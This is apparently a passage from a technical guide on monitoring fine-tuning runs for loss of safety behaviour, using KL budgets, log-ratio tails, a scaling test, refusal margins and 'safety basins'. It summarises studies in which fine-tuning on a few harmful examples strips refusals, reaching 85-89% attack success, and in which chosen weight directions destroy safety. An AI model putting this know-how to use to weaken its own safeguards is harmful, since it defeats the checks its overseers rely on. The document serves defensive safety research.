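Dropping the largest 5% of both the predicted and the measured values made the ratios much steadier. On two models that Lu and Ni had not used to choose this rule, 10 of 12 comparisons agreed within 15%. Trimming is suitable for testing the approximation but not for checking safety. It may discard the responses that changed most, so only the untrimmed KL should count against the budget.

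### The upper tail of the log-ratios

The average KL can stay low while the probabilities of a few tokens change enormously, so the trainer should also record the largest log-ratios and the share of the total KL that comes from the top 1% of tokens. The KL estimate already uses the log-ratios, so the trainer doesn't need to compute them again.

The source of the text matters more here than for the mean. Suppose one position in 1,000 changes as in the two-token example, where a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.52. That token, which has a log-ratio of 6.3, appears about once in 1,900 tokens of new text from the policy but only once in a million tokens of text from the reference. A sample of 10,000 tokens would probably reveal the change if it came from the policy and almost certainly miss it if it came from the reference. Text from the reference is more likely to reveal behaviour that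 the policy has nearly lost.

The lower tail of the log-ratios is a check on the measurement. Over samples from the policy, the reference's probability divided by the policy's averages 1, so at most e⁻⁵ of tokens, or about 0.7%, can have a log-ratio below −5. A clearly larger share in a big sample means the text did not come from the policy that supplied the log-probabilities, perhaps because the generation software was running older weights.

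Both checks follow from the mathematics. Lu and Ni found heavy tails in real language models, but they looked at whole sequences and studied quantisation. Neither check can detect a change that occurs only on prompts outside the sample.

### Signs inside the model

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, give a reason to re-estimate F during a run. They computed F block by block on 100 safety prompts, before and after fine-tuning an aligned model on 100 harmless examples. In the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that produces the layer's feed-forward output, the largest eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold. On science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold. If the KL curvature also rose 11-fold, a quadratic estimate using the old F would be about 11 times too low for a further step along the corresponding eigenvector.

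That conclusion is uncertain, because Guo and colleagues used fixed refusals as the target responses instead of responses sampled from the model. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 0.99 to 0.5, its squared gradient with respect to its own logit rises 2,500-fold, while the true Fisher value rises 25-fold. Part of the increase they measured may therefore reflect the loss of refusals. Re-estimating F on sampled responses takes one backward pass per response and avoids this problem.

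Guo and colleagues also measured a simpler quantity, the highest logit among refusal words minus the highest among compliance words at the first position of the response. Before fine-tuning, this margin was positive near the output. Afterwards it stayed negative, although the refusal signal was still present. The margin needs only one forward pass per prompt and can shrink long before the model's visible answers change. However, it misses refusals in unexpected words, and they compared it before and after training rather than using it to warn of problems during training.

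*RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked a run over time. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became easier to attack, the alignment of its internal refusal directions with the original ones fell from 0.91 to 0.63. Neither this result nor the spikes in principal-subspace overlap that Yang and colleagues observed gives a threshold for stopping a run, so these measures are more useful for deciding when to inspect a run closely than for approving it.

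### The scaling test

After training, the trainer can test the quadratic approximation without computing F. To do this, the trainer adds a fraction α of the final weight change Δθ to the old weights, measures the resulting KL, and divides it by α². If the approximation holds along that line, every fraction gives the same value, ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

Suppose the promoted token in the two-token example begins a compliant answer to a harmful request, and the other token begins a refusal.

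| α | Probability of compliance | KL(old‖new) | KL(old‖new)/α² | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 0.003 | 0.0007 | 0.035 | Refusal |
| 4/7 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.148 | Refusal |
| 6/7 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.452 | Refusal |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.733 | Compliance |

The value in the fourth column rises 21-fold, so the test fails. The corresponding value for KL(new‖old) rises 60-fold, from 0.049 to 2.92. A safety test that checks only the most likely answer would show no change until α reached about 0.99.

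The trainer can estimate KL(old‖new) by scoring the same stored responses at every fraction. Four fractions would take about six minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model at the speed Lu and Ni measured. Estimating KL(new‖old) takes longer because the trainer has to generate new responses for each fraction.

Small fractions need high numerical precision. At α = 1/8, dividing by α² multiplies any error by 64, so a noise floor of 0.2 nats adds 12.8 to the result. Rounding the interpolated weights to 16 bits can also erase much of a small change. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) also reports that computing the KL from only the most probable tokens introduced a small bias, which made the measured value too high at low noise levels.

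Lu and Ni ran this test on real language models, again with rounding errors as the weight change:

| Model and format | Result as α increased |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, three formats | Ratio of measured to predicted KL changed by a factor of 0.99 to 1.05 between α = 1/8 and 1 |
| OLMo-2-7B, 8-bit | Ratio stayed between 1.006 and 1.013 |
| OLMo-2-7B, 4-bit | Ratio rose from 1.05 at α = 1/8 to 1.35 at α = 1 |
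| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8-bit | KL grew as α^0.63, not α² |

The size of the KL did not predict which models would fail. The 4-bit version of OLMo-2 failed with a KL of 20.6 nats per sequence, while Qwen3-8B passed with 29.7. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its component networks. Even a tiny weight change can switch a token to a different component, so the quadratic form was least accurate for the smallest changes. Lu and Ni report this only as an observation, because a control in that experiment failed.

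KL/α² can be constant even when the estimate of F is wrong. On Qwen3-32B, the 4-bit KL was already four times the diagonal prediction at α = 1/4, and it grew only slightly faster than α² from there, so the quadratic approximation was roughly right but the diagonal estimate of F was wrong. If KL/α² changes greatly with α, a better estimate of F at the starting weights will not fix the prediction.

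### When the scaling test misleads

Errors in the quadratic approximation can cancel across contexts. For example, suppose two contexts are equally common, one with the change in the table and the other with the logit of a token that starts at probability 0.5 raised by 4. The average KL/α² is nearly constant, at 1.00, 0.91 and 1.03 for α = 1/7, 4/7 and 1. Yet at α = 1, the quadratic value is too low by a factor of 30 in the first context and 51% too high in the second. Running the test separately on each prompt set, and on the responses that changed most, makes it less likely that such errors will go unnoticed.

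With low-rank adapters, the result depends on what the trainer scales. In the earlier toy model, where the logit is the product of two weights, scaling the changes in both weights by α makes KL/α² rise from 0.19 at α = 1/4 to 0.43 at α = 1. Scaling the change in their product by α makes it fall from 0.49 to 0.43. The trainer should scale the same quantity that the quadratic estimate uses.

The KL along a straight line between checkpoints can also differ from the KL during training, because training follows a different path. In model B from the previous section, the KL stays at or below 0.0002 nats along the curved training path up to t = 2, but it is 0.12 nats halfway along the straight line to the same final weights. The KL can also vary smoothly along the straight line even when there was a large change during training. The KL at the final checkpoint depends only on the final weights, so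 finding out how it changed during training requires measuring it at saved checkpoints.

### Safety basins

Several groups have moved a model's weights along a line and measured its behaviour instead of its KL. Peng and colleagues did this with four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added random noise, scaled to the size of each layer's weights, and counted refusals on 80 harmful requests. Refusals barely changed over a range of noise levels and then collapsed. They called the flat region a safety basin.

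They also fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples for five epochs and projected each epoch's weights onto the straight line between the initial and final weights. The model moved steadily out of the basin, but it stayed inside when they added 100 safe examples to the data. The projection discards all sideways movement, so it shows progress along the line but not how far the path curved.

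A model's average safety score under noise is weak evidence of how well it will withstand fine-tuning. LLaMA2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73, but both lost most of their safety after training on ten harmful examples. Attacks then succeeded on 85% of requests for LLaMA2 and 89% for Vicuna.

The main limitation is that the basins are flat in random directions. *AsFT* (2025) explicitly defines a basin by two random directions and the largest step allowed in each. Fine-tuning updates are not random, so they can do much more damage at the same distance.

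Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared several directions of equal length. On the safety benchmark, they established with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. A direction chosen to do the most harm destroyed every ability at the smallest step tested. The directions of real fine-tuning runs lay between these extremes:

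- The direction towards an official later version of the model resembled random noise.
- The direction from one epoch of ordinary instruction data had a narrower flat region with steeper edges.
- The direction from ten steps on harmful data quickly removed safety but left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact.

Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee from the basin, but it covers only tiny changes to the weights. It applies to a model with random noise added to its weights. At a noise level of 0.003, the guaranteed safety score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 once fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance of 0.004. The noise itself moves the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model by about 250. In the RoBERTa runs described earlier, even the most heavily penalised fine-tunes moved the weights by 0.28.

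The sharp edges depend partly on the measure. Chen and colleagues found flat regions with abrupt edges when they scored generated answers as right or wrong, but smooth curves when they scored likelihoods. Similarly, in the table for the scaling test, the most likely answer stays the same while the KL rises steadily. Chen and colleagues argue that thresholds are not the whole explanation, because the wording of answers often changed inside the basin while the final answer stayed correct.

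Passing a refusal test doesn't show how close the model is to failing. The KL on safety prompts and the refusal margin can show that, but judging whether the behaviour is acceptable still requires the generated responses.

### Choosing a response

Choosing the best of many checkpoints and evaluating it on the same prompts makes it look better than it is. Lu and Ni saw this when they used one set of sequences both to choose a mix of weight formats and to predict its KL. Because of this selection, the true KL was 16% to 44% higher than predicted with eight sequences, and about 2% higher with 256. A final decision should use prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

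| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| One update exceeds its KL budget | Undo it and take a smaller step |
| Predicted and measured KL disagree, but KL/α² is constant | Re-estimate the Fisher matrix in 32-bit precision, without the diagonal shortcut |
| KL/α² changes with α | Stop relying on the quadratic form and measure the KL directly |
| More than 0.7% of log-ratios fall below −5 in a large policy sample | Generate new text and measure the KL again |
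| KL from a reset reference is small, but the run is long | Measure the KL from the original model |
| The mean KL is low, but a few log-ratios are very large | Read those responses and build a new prompt set around them |
| The refusal margin shrinks while the refusal rate stays the same | Return to an earlier checkpoint and take smaller steps |
| The KL on held-out safety prompts exceeds its budget, or refusals fall too far | Reject the checkpoint |
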